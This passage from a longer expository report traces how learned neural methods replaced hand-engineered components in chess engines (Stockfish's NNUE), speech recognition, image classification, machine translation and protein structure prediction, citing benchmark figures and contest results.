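Even so, the network roughly halved Stockfish's speed. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version examined more than 50 million positions per second, about 500 times as many as Leela. By the same rough rule as before, halving the speed reduces search depth by about 0.4 of a half-move. A network as slow as Leela's would have reduced it by nearly four half-moves, and NeuroChess shows how much even two can matter.

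A few people could also train a strong NNUE network within days, because it learned from positions that an existing program had already scored. Those scores came partly from the hand-written evaluation function that the network later replaced.

### Stockfish with both evaluation functions

NNUE entered the official Stockfish code on 6 August 2020. It led by about 93 Elo in the test of 60,000 games, and by 89 Elo when Stockfish's developers ran 40,000 slower games on eight processor threads. Copeland put the improvement over Stockfish 11 at more than 100 Elo, which would normally have taken about two years. In a 600-game tournament on Chess.com shortly before, Stockfish with a network, Stockfish 11 and Leela had performed almost equally well. The networks were improving quickly that summer, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

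The AlphaZero match had left open whether Stockfish's alpha-beta search was its main weakness. It evidently was not, because in these tests Stockfish became much stronger when the developers kept the search and changed the evaluation function. Stockfish has won every TCEC season since then.

Within weeks, in August 2020, the developers patched Stockfish to use the network only when material was fairly balanced, and the old evaluation function otherwise. When one side is far ahead in material, even a crude evaluation usually identifies the winner, so speed matters more than accuracy. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the change made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September. Against version 11, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

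By August 2023 Stockfish's old evaluation function did little, and the developers tested the program without it. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing the function lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, with a margin of error of about one point. In the first test, the version without it won 24,916 games and lost 25,592. The developers removed it anyway. They had kept it partly in the hope that it would supply ideas for the network or the search, but it hadn't. They wrote that it was probably the best of its kind, but that it made up a quarter of the program's code and was no longer worth maintaining.

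Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without hand-written evaluation, which by then had been used only for positions that are easy to judge. A second, smaller network took over those positions. The developers retired it in 2026 with Stockfish 19 because it misjudged some of them.

### Why the hybrid phase was longer in chess

Stockfish used both learned and engineered evaluation for three years. In Go, only two years passed between AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui and the publication of AlphaGo Zero, and the engineered part was less useful from the start. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning in games, says that no scientist had found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn from game records or self-play. This is slightly overstated, since people did write patterns for rollouts. But the patterns only helped choose moves in quick games, and the program still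 had to play each game to the end to get a single noisy result. Once a network could judge the position directly, rollouts no longer saved computation. In chess, the engineered evaluation function was good enough to beat any human and faster than the network, so it remained useful in lopsided positions.

The two teams also had different aims. DeepMind wanted to show that a program could learn Go without human knowledge, so it started from scratch. Stockfish's developers were improving an existing program through thousands of small tests, so they had reason to keep a part that still added 20 Elo. Leela's history suggests that this difference in approach mattered as much as the choice of game. Its developers began with the AlphaZero method and never had a hand-written evaluation function to remove, so Leela had no hybrid phase.

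### Chess programs in 2026

Stockfish remains the strongest chess program. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a rating list from 19 April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. With a 208-point lead, Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela, but it scored only 57.5% in their 2025 TCEC final. The list and the tournament use different hardware and opponents, and Leela depends heavily on fast graphics processors. In the 2026 final, Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Progress in chess software can also benefit old computers. In an experiment described in GRYOnline.pl's *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena*, a modern chess program on a machine from 1995 beat an older program on a modern PC.

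Stockfish 18, from January 2026, learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by its rival Leela. A slow network can score such positions without a time limit because this happens before any game is played, and the fast network then learns to imitate those scores. Developers have also gone back to designing some of the inputs, though training still determines how these affect the evaluation. Version 18 has inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns.

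People still design the search. Silver and colleagues describe several rules that Stockfish used to skip unpromising lines. One rule tests what happens if a player passes, which chess forbids. If that player still stands well, an actual move would almost certainly be even better, so the program can drop the line. The rule fails in the rare positions where every move makes things worse for the player, and programmers have written further rules to detect those. Stockfish 18 refined the search further, for example by correcting evaluations with patterns the program finds as it searches. Leela's tree search is simpler and relies more on its network, but people designed it too.

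Even a network that plays without search can depend heavily on search for its training. The network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* has 270 million weights and a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess. Lichess ratings aren't comparable with those on the computer rating list. Producing the network's training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish analysis on a single processor. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks plays at grandmaster level when it just picks the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

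General language models are much weaker at chess. In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, in which a small language model reads the output of a network taken from Leela, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives ratings of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for the Leela network alone. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

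## How did speech recognition change over?

A speech recogniser has more parts to replace than a chess program, in which a learned network replaced the evaluation function and left the search in place. Learned methods replaced the recogniser's parts at different times. Statistical models replaced hand-written rules in the 1970s and 1980s. Neural networks replaced one part of those models around 2011, and from 2014 single networks began to do the work of most of the remaining parts.

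### The five parts of a recogniser

For about three decades, most strong recognisers had the same five parts. The first computed *acoustic features*. Every 10 milliseconds, it took a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound and reduced it to a few dozen numbers. The standard method measured the energy at different frequencies, spaced roughly as in human hearing, then transformed the measurements to make them less redundant. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) call this step "highly engineered", because people designed it to discard whatever seemed irrelevant to telling sounds apart.

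The *acoustic model* scores how well each window fits each speech sound. Engineers divided words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and usually divided each phoneme into three states: a beginning, a middle and an end. A "t" sounds different before "ee" than before "oo", so each phoneme needed a separate version for every combination of the phonemes before and after it. With 40 phonemes, that makes 64,000 versions and 192,000 states. Few of these states occurred often enough to train, so engineers merged similar ones until several thousand remained.

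A *pronunciation dictionary*, largely written by hand, lists the phonemes in each word. The *language model* gives the probability of a sequence of words. The usual kind, an N-gram model, is based on counts of how often each word follows the previous two or three in a large collection of text. The language model was therefore learned from data early on.

Finally, the *decoder* searches for the word sequence W that maximizes P(X|W) · P(W), where X stands for the acoustic features. The acoustic model and the dictionary supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second. Suppose someone says "less than ten" and the first factor is five times as high for "tin" as for "ten". If the language model makes "ten" a thousand times as likely as "tin" after "less than", the product is 200 times as high for "ten", so the decoder chooses "ten".

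### From Hearsay and Harpy to hidden Markov models

In 1971 a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell recommended giving speech recognisers many more kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to grammar and meaning. The US defence research agency DARPA then paid several groups to build such systems by 1976. The systems had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences.

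Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon University, followed this recommendation closely. Separate modules for syllables, words, grammar and meaning wrote hypotheses to a shared "blackboard", where other modules could extend or reject them. When a user asked a library database "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", one module also proposed the incorrect phrase "are Reddy cited by", which the system extended for several steps before dropping it.

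Harpy, from the same university, used much of the same knowledge but compiled nearly all of it in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which each path was a permitted sentence. Compiling took 13 hours. To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through the network from left to right and kept only the paths that scored close to the best one, a method called beam search. On the same test sentences, Harpy misinterpreted 5% and Hearsay-II 9%, and Harpy used a third as much computation. It could keep doubtful paths for longer, but it also had better rules for how neighbouring words run together, and its builders had tuned it more.

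Harpy's knowledge was still written by hand. According to the abstract of *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy took its network structure from the earlier program Dragon but left out Dragon's probabilities for moving between states. Later systems used probabilities again and learned most of them from recordings.

These systems used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a sequence of states that can't be observed directly. At each 10-millisecond step, the model either stays in the same state or moves to another, and the current state produces the features of that moment. The model represents a drawn-out vowel as more steps in the same state. A Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, describes the features each state tends to produce.

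Fitting the bell curves requires matching each window of sound to a state, but transcripts don't show which windows belong to which states. The training program starts with a guess, fits the curves, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019) still built a system of this kind as a first stage in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*. Their initial guess spread the states evenly over each recording, and they set the probabilities of moving between states by hand.

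Many experts doubted hidden Markov models. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that linguists knew no natural language is a Markov process, and that AI researchers didn't expect anything so simple to capture grammar or meaning. They answer that using the model doesn't mean assuming that language is a Markov process, since the designer can add states to record anything in the past that matters. Baker and Reddy helped build the early systems, so this is the winning side's account, but the results support it. Sphinx-I, a hidden Markov system from 1987, could recognise speakers it hadn't been trained on, and Sphinx-II had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

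There is no clear date when learned methods first matched engineered ones in speech recognition, because the tests changed. The systems of 1976 answered questions in small artificial languages, while later tests measured word errors in much freer speech. This first switch to learned methods was also incomplete, since people still designed the features, chose the phonemes and wrote the dictionary.

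### Neural networks replace the Gaussians

Around 1990, several groups tried replacing only the Gaussian mixtures in a standard recogniser with a neural network. Bourlard and Morgan's *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* describes fairly simple networks that did this. A network estimates the probability of each state given the sound, but the Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Dividing the network's output by how common the state is gives a number proportional to the second probability. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.3 and a certain vowel 0.2, but silence fills 20% of all windows and the vowel 1%, the scores become 1.5 and 20, so the vowel fits the sound much better.

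Speech researchers call these systems hybrids, although the network and the Markov model do different jobs. The network scores sounds, and the Markov model strings them together. Stockfish 12 was a hybrid in a stricter sense, because its two evaluation functions did the same job. "Tandem" systems come closer to that stricter sense, since they fed a network's outputs to the Gaussian mixtures alongside the hand-designed features. Hinton and colleagues write that this was the main practical use of neural networks in speech at the time. Networks with a single hidden layer didn't improve on Gaussian mixtures enough to replace them.

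The gains came about twenty years later, and the first was small. In 2009, researchers presented a neural network with up to eight hidden layers that recognised phonemes in TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that it did only slightly better than the best earlier single system. But the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged Microsoft's researchers to keep working on neural networks.

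Seide, Li and Yu then tested the method on phone calls in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011). Their network lowered the *word error rate* from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Neither system adapted to individual speakers. Adaptation helps Gaussian systems more, so the network's lead over the best of them was probably smaller. A year later, Hinton and colleagues from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that deep networks had worked well on five large-vocabulary tasks, in some cases beating the best previous results by a wide margin.

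Deng and colleagues give three reasons why networks succeeded this time. The networks had more layers, they could be trained because of faster hardware and better starting weights, and they distinguished thousands of states that depend on neighbouring sounds. The first successful groups had pre-trained each layer without labels, a celebrated step that later work showed was unnecessary when plenty of transcribed speech was available. Training had been too slow for anyone to check which parts of the method mattered.

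The new acoustic model could go into existing recognisers with little change to the decoder, so groups kept decades of earlier work. But it made the standard input features out of date. Those features were designed to overlap little because Gaussian mixtures handle overlapping inputs badly. Networks don't have this weakness and did better with simpler measurements of energy at each frequency.

Researchers kept using Gaussian mixtures to help train neural networks. Each window of training sound needs a label for the state it belongs to, and researchers took these labels from a Gaussian system, much as Stockfish's first network learned partly from the hand-written evaluation. By 2016 the labels no longer helped. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 8.8% for a network trained on Gaussian labels and 8.6% for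 the same network trained without them. Lüscher and colleagues still used a Gaussian system to produce labels in 2019.

### Switchboard from 43% to 5.8%

Switchboard is a collection of phone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and researchers have used it as a benchmark since the 1990s. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues) collects most of the figures below. The last two come from *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) and from Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft.

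| Year | System | Word error rate | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov recogniser | 43% | Starting point |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | "Careful engineering" |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | Better software and features tuned by training |
| About 2013 | Several groups | 12–14% | Neural acoustic models |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | Two kinds of network trained together |
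| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | More recordings, more varied networks, stronger language models |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | Three kinds of network combined |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | Neural language models and many networks combined |

The error rate fell by about 65% between 1995 and 2004, before deep networks arrived, and by about 62% between 2004 and 2016. The established method was therefore improving quickly for much of this time, whereas the engineered method in the crossing-curve model stays constant. The early error rates come from different yearly evaluations, so they are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

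Learning and engineering are hard to separate in this series. The Gaussian systems learned from recordings, but many of their gains came from hand-designed methods, such as rescaling frequencies to account for the length of the speaker's vocal tract. The neural systems also needed plenty of engineering. Microsoft's full system still used merged phoneme states, hand-made pronunciation dictionaries and an N-gram model for its first pass. One of its networks had an error rate of 10.0% when trained on 300 hours of speech and 8.6% with 2,000 hours. Adding neural language models lowered the rate to 6.6%, and combining the network with others gave the final 5.8%.

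In May 2015, IBM researchers predicted that machines would match human accuracy on the Switchboard test within a decade, probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Microsoft announced human parity the next year, using about as much transcribed speech as IBM had. This was partly because Microsoft compared its system with a higher human error rate. IBM had assumed a rate of about 4%, which Microsoft's Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". They sent the test recordings to professional transcribers, who made 5.9% errors. But *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) describes a second test of human listeners, which found that machines had not quite reached parity on Switchboard and were far from it on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives.

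### Deep Speech drops the dictionary

In 2016, Saon and colleagues asked whether speech expertise was still necessary, or whether one could just train a neural network on recordings and transcripts. Hannun, Case and colleagues at Baidu had already tried something close to that in *Deep Speech* (2014). They trained a network to convert a spectrogram, a record of the energy at each frequency over time, into letters without using phonemes, a pronunciation dictionary or a hidden Markov model.

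Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains the network on transcripts that don't mark when each letter occurs. At each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". Merging consecutive repeats and then deleting the blanks turns a sequence of these symbols into text. With three time steps and an underscore for the blank, five sequences produce the word "at": "aat", "att", "a_t", "_at" and "at_". Training raises the total probability of all sequences that produce the correct transcript.

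Deep Speech's network spelled words phonetically. For one seven-word question it produced "arther n tickets for the game", with two words wrong and one missing, an error rate of 43%. An N-gram model trained on 220 million phrases corrected this to "are there any tickets for the game". Deep Speech was therefore end-to-end only from audio to letters, and it still used a separate language model and a beam search.

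The table gives error rates on the full test, which combines Switchboard and CallHome calls. Hannun and colleagues took the figures for the other systems from earlier papers.

| System | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian system | 300 | 25.8% |
| Neural hybrid A | 300 | 20.5% |
| Neural hybrid B | 300 | 18.4% |
| Deep Speech | 300 | 25.9% |
| Neural hybrid A, more data | 2,000 | 19.9% |
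| Deep Speech, more data | 2,300 | 16.0% |

Trained on 300 hours of speech, Deep Speech did about as well as the Gaussian system and clearly worse than both neural hybrids. Trained on more than seven times as much, it beat both hybrids. The extra data lowered Deep Speech's error rate by almost ten points and hybrid A's by less than one. Koehn and Knowles found the same pattern in translation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The 16.0% comes from averaging four networks, while the 25.9% comes from one smaller network. Hybrid B, which had the best earlier result, was trained on only 300 hours of speech. The table also leaves out the full-test result of the strongest hybrid of the time, IBM's 2014 system. That system had an error rate of 10.4% on the Switchboard half and 19.1% on the CallHome half, though the second figure was not published until IBM's 2015 paper. The two halves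 contain almost equal numbers of words, so IBM's system averaged about 14.8%, better than Deep Speech, with about an eighth of the recordings. IBM's 2015 hybrid, trained on roughly 2,000 hours, averaged about 11%. Deep Speech had therefore beaten the hybrids with published full-test results, but not the best hybrids.

Deep Speech had a clearer advantage in noise. Hannun and colleagues mixed background sounds into its training recordings, then tested it on speech recorded in places such as a crowded cafeteria and a moving car. Its error rate was 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best of four commercial systems. The researchers built this test themselves and excluded recordings for which any system returned no answer.

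Dropping the dictionary also makes it easier to add a language, because nobody has to list its phonemes and the pronunciation of each word. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes recognisers for English and Mandarin that required "essentially no expert knowledge of the languages".

### Hybrids still ahead in 2019

Five years after Deep Speech, Lüscher and colleagues compared the two approaches on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Their end-to-end system used attention, a method borrowed from translation. With attention, the network learns which parts of the recording to use when it outputs each piece of a word. The researchers scored both systems on clean recordings and on more difficult ones.

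The hybrid system's lead over the attention system shrank as the training data grew. With 100 hours of training speech, the hybrid had an error rate of 5.8% on clean recordings and the attention system 14.7%. With 960 hours, the rates were 4.4% and 4.8%. On difficult recordings, the rates were 18.6% and 40.8% with 100 hours, and 10.0% and 15.4% with 960 hours. These tests exaggerate the hybrid's lead because only the hybrid used a language model.

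The best hybrid, with much stronger language models, reached error rates of 2.3% on clean speech and 5.0% on difficult speech. Another group's attention system came close, with 2.5% and 5.8%, after training on artificially altered copies of the recordings. Lüscher and colleagues' best attention system, trained without such copies, made far more errors than the hybrid on difficult speech. As with the neural translation systems of 2017 and 2019, better training methods seem to have partly substituted for more data.

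Speech recognizers had by then combined neural networks with hidden Markov models for almost thirty years, while Stockfish combined its two evaluation functions for three. One reason the hybrid lasted is that it kept improving, since each advance in neural networks could be used in its acoustic model or language model as well as in an end-to-end system. In the 2019 hybrid, replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a network cut the error rate on clean speech from 8.4% to 4.4%, even though the system kept its dictionary and phoneme states.

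### What recognisers keep and drop

Some researchers still used hybrids in 2025. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) covers four kinds of recogniser: attention systems, CTC systems, transducers and factored hybrids. A transducer resembles a CTC system but also uses the text it has already produced. A factored hybrid keeps the phonemes and the Markov model but no longer needs the procedure for merging similar states.

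The other three kinds can work without phonemes, the dictionary and labels from a Gaussian system. They usually still start from spectrogram-like features, and researchers often add a separately trained language model because there is far more text to train it on than recorded speech. Many of these systems also choose their final words with a form of beam search, the method Harpy introduced in 1976.

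## Why were vision, translation and protein structure prediction replaced within a few years?

Hybrid systems lasted almost thirty years in speech recognition, but learned methods took over the leading entries in image recognition, translation and protein structure prediction within about two to four years. Those three fields each had a regular public contest, and the results show the change from one round to the next.

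### Image recognition, 2010–2015

Before 2012, the best image recognisers started from hand-designed features. The best known, SIFT, divides a small square patch of an image into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in every cell, which gives 128 numbers. HOG does much the same on a regular grid across a larger window. A Fisher vector condenses an image's thousands of patches by recording how they differ, on average, from a set of typical patches. A learned classifier then uses these numbers to choose a category. This method was engineered in the same sense as a chess evaluation function with hand-chosen features and tuned weights.

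ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010, its yearly challenge gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe a network with 60 million weights that learned features from the pixels. Their entry, now known as AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with an error rate of 16.4%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. It used Fisher vectors computed from several kinds of hand-designed features, according to the team's abstract (ImageNet, 2012). AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's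 improvement was equal to three to six years of progress at the earlier rate.

The winning error rates come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for 2015, from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner's features | Error rate | Share of the previous winner's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Hand-designed | 25.8% | 9% |
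| 2012 | Learned (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Learned (Clarifai) | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Learned (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Learned (ResNet) | 3.6% | 47% |

The winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet did, though AlexNet's victory is more famous. ResNet was the first winner to beat a trained human, whose error rate on this task is about 5%.

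Most teams switched to convolutional networks within a year. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), 13 of the 18 classification teams used only convolutional networks, three combined them with hand-designed features, and two used hand-designed features alone. Results with hand-designed features were still improving. A team from the National University of Singapore used them to reach a 22.4% error rate, with about 15% fewer errors than the Tokyo team had made the year before. At that pace, matching the 2013 winner with hand-designed features would have taken another four years.

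The Singapore team came second in 2013 with a hybrid that added networks to its traditional system and had an error rate of 13.0%. Oxford's network alone had an error rate of 17.7% and its hand-designed features alone 23.1%, but together they reached 15.2%. The benefit of adding hand-designed features was much smaller a year later. Another team that included Singapore researchers lowered its error rate from 10.3% to 9.8% by adding traditional features and a new way of merging the results, which put it sixth among the teams that used only the provided images. The one team that relied on hand-designed features alone in 2014 had an error rate of 99.5%, no better than random guessing, so something had presumably gone wrong with the entry.

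Object detection, another part of the same challenge, switched to learned methods more slowly. A detector has to find objects of 200 kinds and draw a box around each. Its score, mean average precision, is higher when it finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The 2013 winner, from the University of Amsterdam and the company Euvision, described candidate boxes with a colour version of SIFT. It scored 19.2% this way and 22.6% when a convolutional network also estimated which objects were likely to be in the picture. New York University's convolutional network scored 19.4% with extra training images. A University of Illinois group tested a network with minimal engineering, which scored 1.0%.

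Neural networks led ImageNet's detection contest in 2014. GoogLeNet, which was first trained on the classification images, scored 43.9%. Among teams that used only the detection images, a Singapore team won with 37.2%, and its system still included traditional features. Many entries that year followed R-CNN, a design from Berkeley in which a separate program proposes candidate boxes and a network classifies what is in each. This made detection similar to image classification, which networks already did well. The organisers had also added training labels, but these explain little of the improvement. In Berkeley's tests, which ImageNet published with the 2014 results, the new labels raised R-CNN's score only from 29.7% to 31.2%.

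### Translation, 2014–2017

Machine translation had already moved from hand-written rules to phrase-based statistical systems. These searched for the combination of phrases with the highest total score, which they calculated from hand-designed features such as how often a phrase pair occurred and how natural the result sounded.

Researchers first added neural networks to statistical translation systems as extra features. In rescoring, the simplest arrangement, the statistical system produced perhaps a thousand candidate translations and a network helped reorder them. *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014) put a network inside the search for translations. The network predicted each English word from the three English words before it and eleven words of the original sentence.

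The search needed about 1,200 such predictions for every word of the original, which took an ordinary network nearly 11 seconds. Devlin and colleagues cut this to less than a thousandth of a second. They trained the network so that a single raw output could serve as a probability, so it didn't have to compute outputs for all 32,000 words in its vocabulary. They also calculated in advance what each word in each position would add to the first layer, so the program only had to sum stored numbers. Stockfish's network later used a similar shortcut.

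The networks raised the BLEU score on Arabic–English from 49.8 to 52.8, in a system that was already slightly better than the winner of a 2012 government evaluation. On Chinese–English, they raised the score by 1.3 points. They also raised a much simpler statistical system from 43.4 to 49.7 on Arabic–English. That almost equalled the stronger system without the networks, even though researchers had refined the stronger system's features over several years.

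In the 2014 talk *Deep NN for SMT*, Schwenk still treated a translation system made entirely of neural networks as a vision for the future. A University of Montreal team entered one in WMT, the field's yearly contest, in 2015. Almost none of the competing systems were neural, and the team's system was among the best for English–German.

The 2016 contest covered twelve translation directions. Judges ranked competing translations of the same sentences, and the organisers turned about 570,000 pairwise comparisons into a score for each system, with zero close to average. The table gives the results from *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) for the nine directions with a purely neural entry.

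| Direction | Best neural system | Best other system | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.82 | 0.25 (statistical) | Neural |
| Czech–English | 0.62 | 0.32 (statistical) | Neural |
| English–Czech | 0.59 | 0.34 (statistical) | Neural |
| English–German | 0.49 | 0.29 (statistical) | Neural |
| English–Romanian | 0.45 | 0.43 (several systems combined) | Tie |
| Romanian–English | 0.38 | 0.58 (statistical) | Tie |
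| English–Finnish | 0.31 | 0.36 (statistical) | Tie |
| Russian–English | 0.16 | 0.45 (hybrid) | Tie |
| English–Russian | 0.26 | 0.79 (rule-based) | Rule-based |

How decisive the neural lead looks depends on which systems are compared. Neural systems ranked first alone in four directions. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) compares them only with phrase-based systems and counts a significant lead in eight of the nine directions. According to the WMT (2016) programme, the hybrid in the Russian–English group used neural models as features in a phrase-based system. For English–Russian, a rule-based system from the company PROMT won easily, although two later paradigms had supposedly made such systems obsolete.

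The University of Edinburgh built most of the winning neural systems. Statistical systems had a big advantage over earlier neural ones because their language models could learn from text in a single language. For German–English, the largest collection of translated text contained 2.4 million sentence pairs, while the organisers supplied 146 million sentences of English news. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, used such text by machine-translating it into the other language to create extra sentence pairs for training. They also split rare words into smaller pieces so that the network could handle words outside a fixed vocabulary. These and other changes added 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points to their earlier systems.

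Outside the contest, the evidence was less clear. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) describes a 2017 comparison on product listings, patents and online courses, in which human judges found that neural translation had not fully reached phrase-based quality. The blogger srconstantin, reviewing the field in January 2017, couldn't tell whether neural networks had improved BLEU scores. But that review compared scores from different languages and test sets, which is a poor way to measure progress. BLEU is also unreliable for comparing different kinds of system. Bojar and colleagues found that rule-based systems got much lower BLEU scores than their human rankings would suggest, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a training step that raised BLEU but barely changed human ratings. WMT avoided both problems by asking people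 to compare translations of the same sentences. By its 2017 round, almost all entries were neural.

### Protein structure, 2016–2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years, the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not published, or are about to work out. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* says that teams have three weeks to submit their predictions.

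The main score, GDT, compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the experimental structure. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it, the score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a model has 30% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 75% within 4 and 93% within 8, its GDT is 62. Such a model has roughly the right overall shape but many wrong details.

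If a protein resembled one with a known structure, programs could use that structure as a template. For other proteins, they relied on physics and fragment assembly. The leading program of this kind, Rosetta, came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. It borrowed short fragments from known structures, tried many combinations of them, and mostly kept changes that improved a score. People had written the terms of that score, such as penalties for overlapping atoms.

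The hybrid phase began with contact prediction. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other. Programs looked for such pairs across thousands of related proteins, at first with statistics and later with neural networks. They then added these learned predictions to the hand-written physics score, so that it favoured candidate shapes in which the predicted pairs touched.

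According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, prediction accuracy improved only slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and methods still could not predict difficult proteins accurately. For proteins without a usable template, the best models averaged a GDT of about 53 in 2016 and 66 in 2018. DeepMind's first AlphaFold led this category in 2018, but it still combined learned and engineered parts. A network predicted distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure bent the chain to match them while a term from Rosetta kept the atoms apart.

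AlphaFold 2, which predicted structures with a network trained end-to-end, entered the CASP competition in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives its median GDT, an accuracy score out of 100, as 92.4, in the range of experimental structures. Teams entered under code numbers, and the assessor Nick Grishin remarked of AlphaFold 2, number 427, that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the second-best models scored below 60. On one of these, a receptor from a single-celled organism, it scored about 80 and the next groups about 55.

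The organisers also rank groups by how many standard deviations their models lie above the average. AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 and the runner-up 1.00, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. The runner-up was Baker's group, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Other groups had also improved greatly since 2018, so AlphaFold 2's lead understates how far the field had moved. The two years between rounds make the change look more abrupt than it was, since nobody outside DeepMind saw the intermediate versions.

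### What made the changes quick

| | Image classification | Translation | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest began | 2010 | 2006 | 1994 |
| Hybrids among the leaders | 2013 | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 |
| First win for a fully learned system | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Engineered methods gone from most leading entries | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 |

A shared benchmark probably helped in each case. Researchers could see that AlexNet had won on the same images the other teams used, and they could copy it. Krizhevsky shared the core of his code with the Singapore team. In 2013 a Berkeley group entered a reproduction of AlexNet, mainly to provide a free version for others. The reproduction would have beaten every 2012 entry except the original.

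But having a benchmark didn't make the first win come sooner. The ImageNet challenge had run for two years when a learned system first won it, WMT for ten and CASP for 26. For most of that time, the contests measured the progress of engineered methods.

Large public datasets were the second advantage. Vision researchers had ImageNet's labelled photographs, translation researchers had the proceedings of the European Parliament, and biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public databank since the 1970s. Earlier failures fit this explanation fairly well. In 1988 Ning Qian and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network on about a hundred proteins to predict whether an amino acid was part of a helix, a strand or neither. It was about 64% accurate, and the task was far simpler than predicting a full structure. In the 1990s, researchers tried neural translation with tiny vocabularies.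 Convolutional networks were already the most accurate method for recognizing handwritten digits by 1998, with error rates of 0.7% to 0.8% according to srconstantin, but digits are so small and simple that 60,000 examples were enough.

These early cases don't show whether scarce data or slow computers held learned methods back, because slow computers would have ruled out larger networks even with more data. Plentiful data wasn't enough on its own. The Protein Data Bank passed 100,000 structures in 2014, but hard proteins were still mostly unsolved in the 2016 CASP round.

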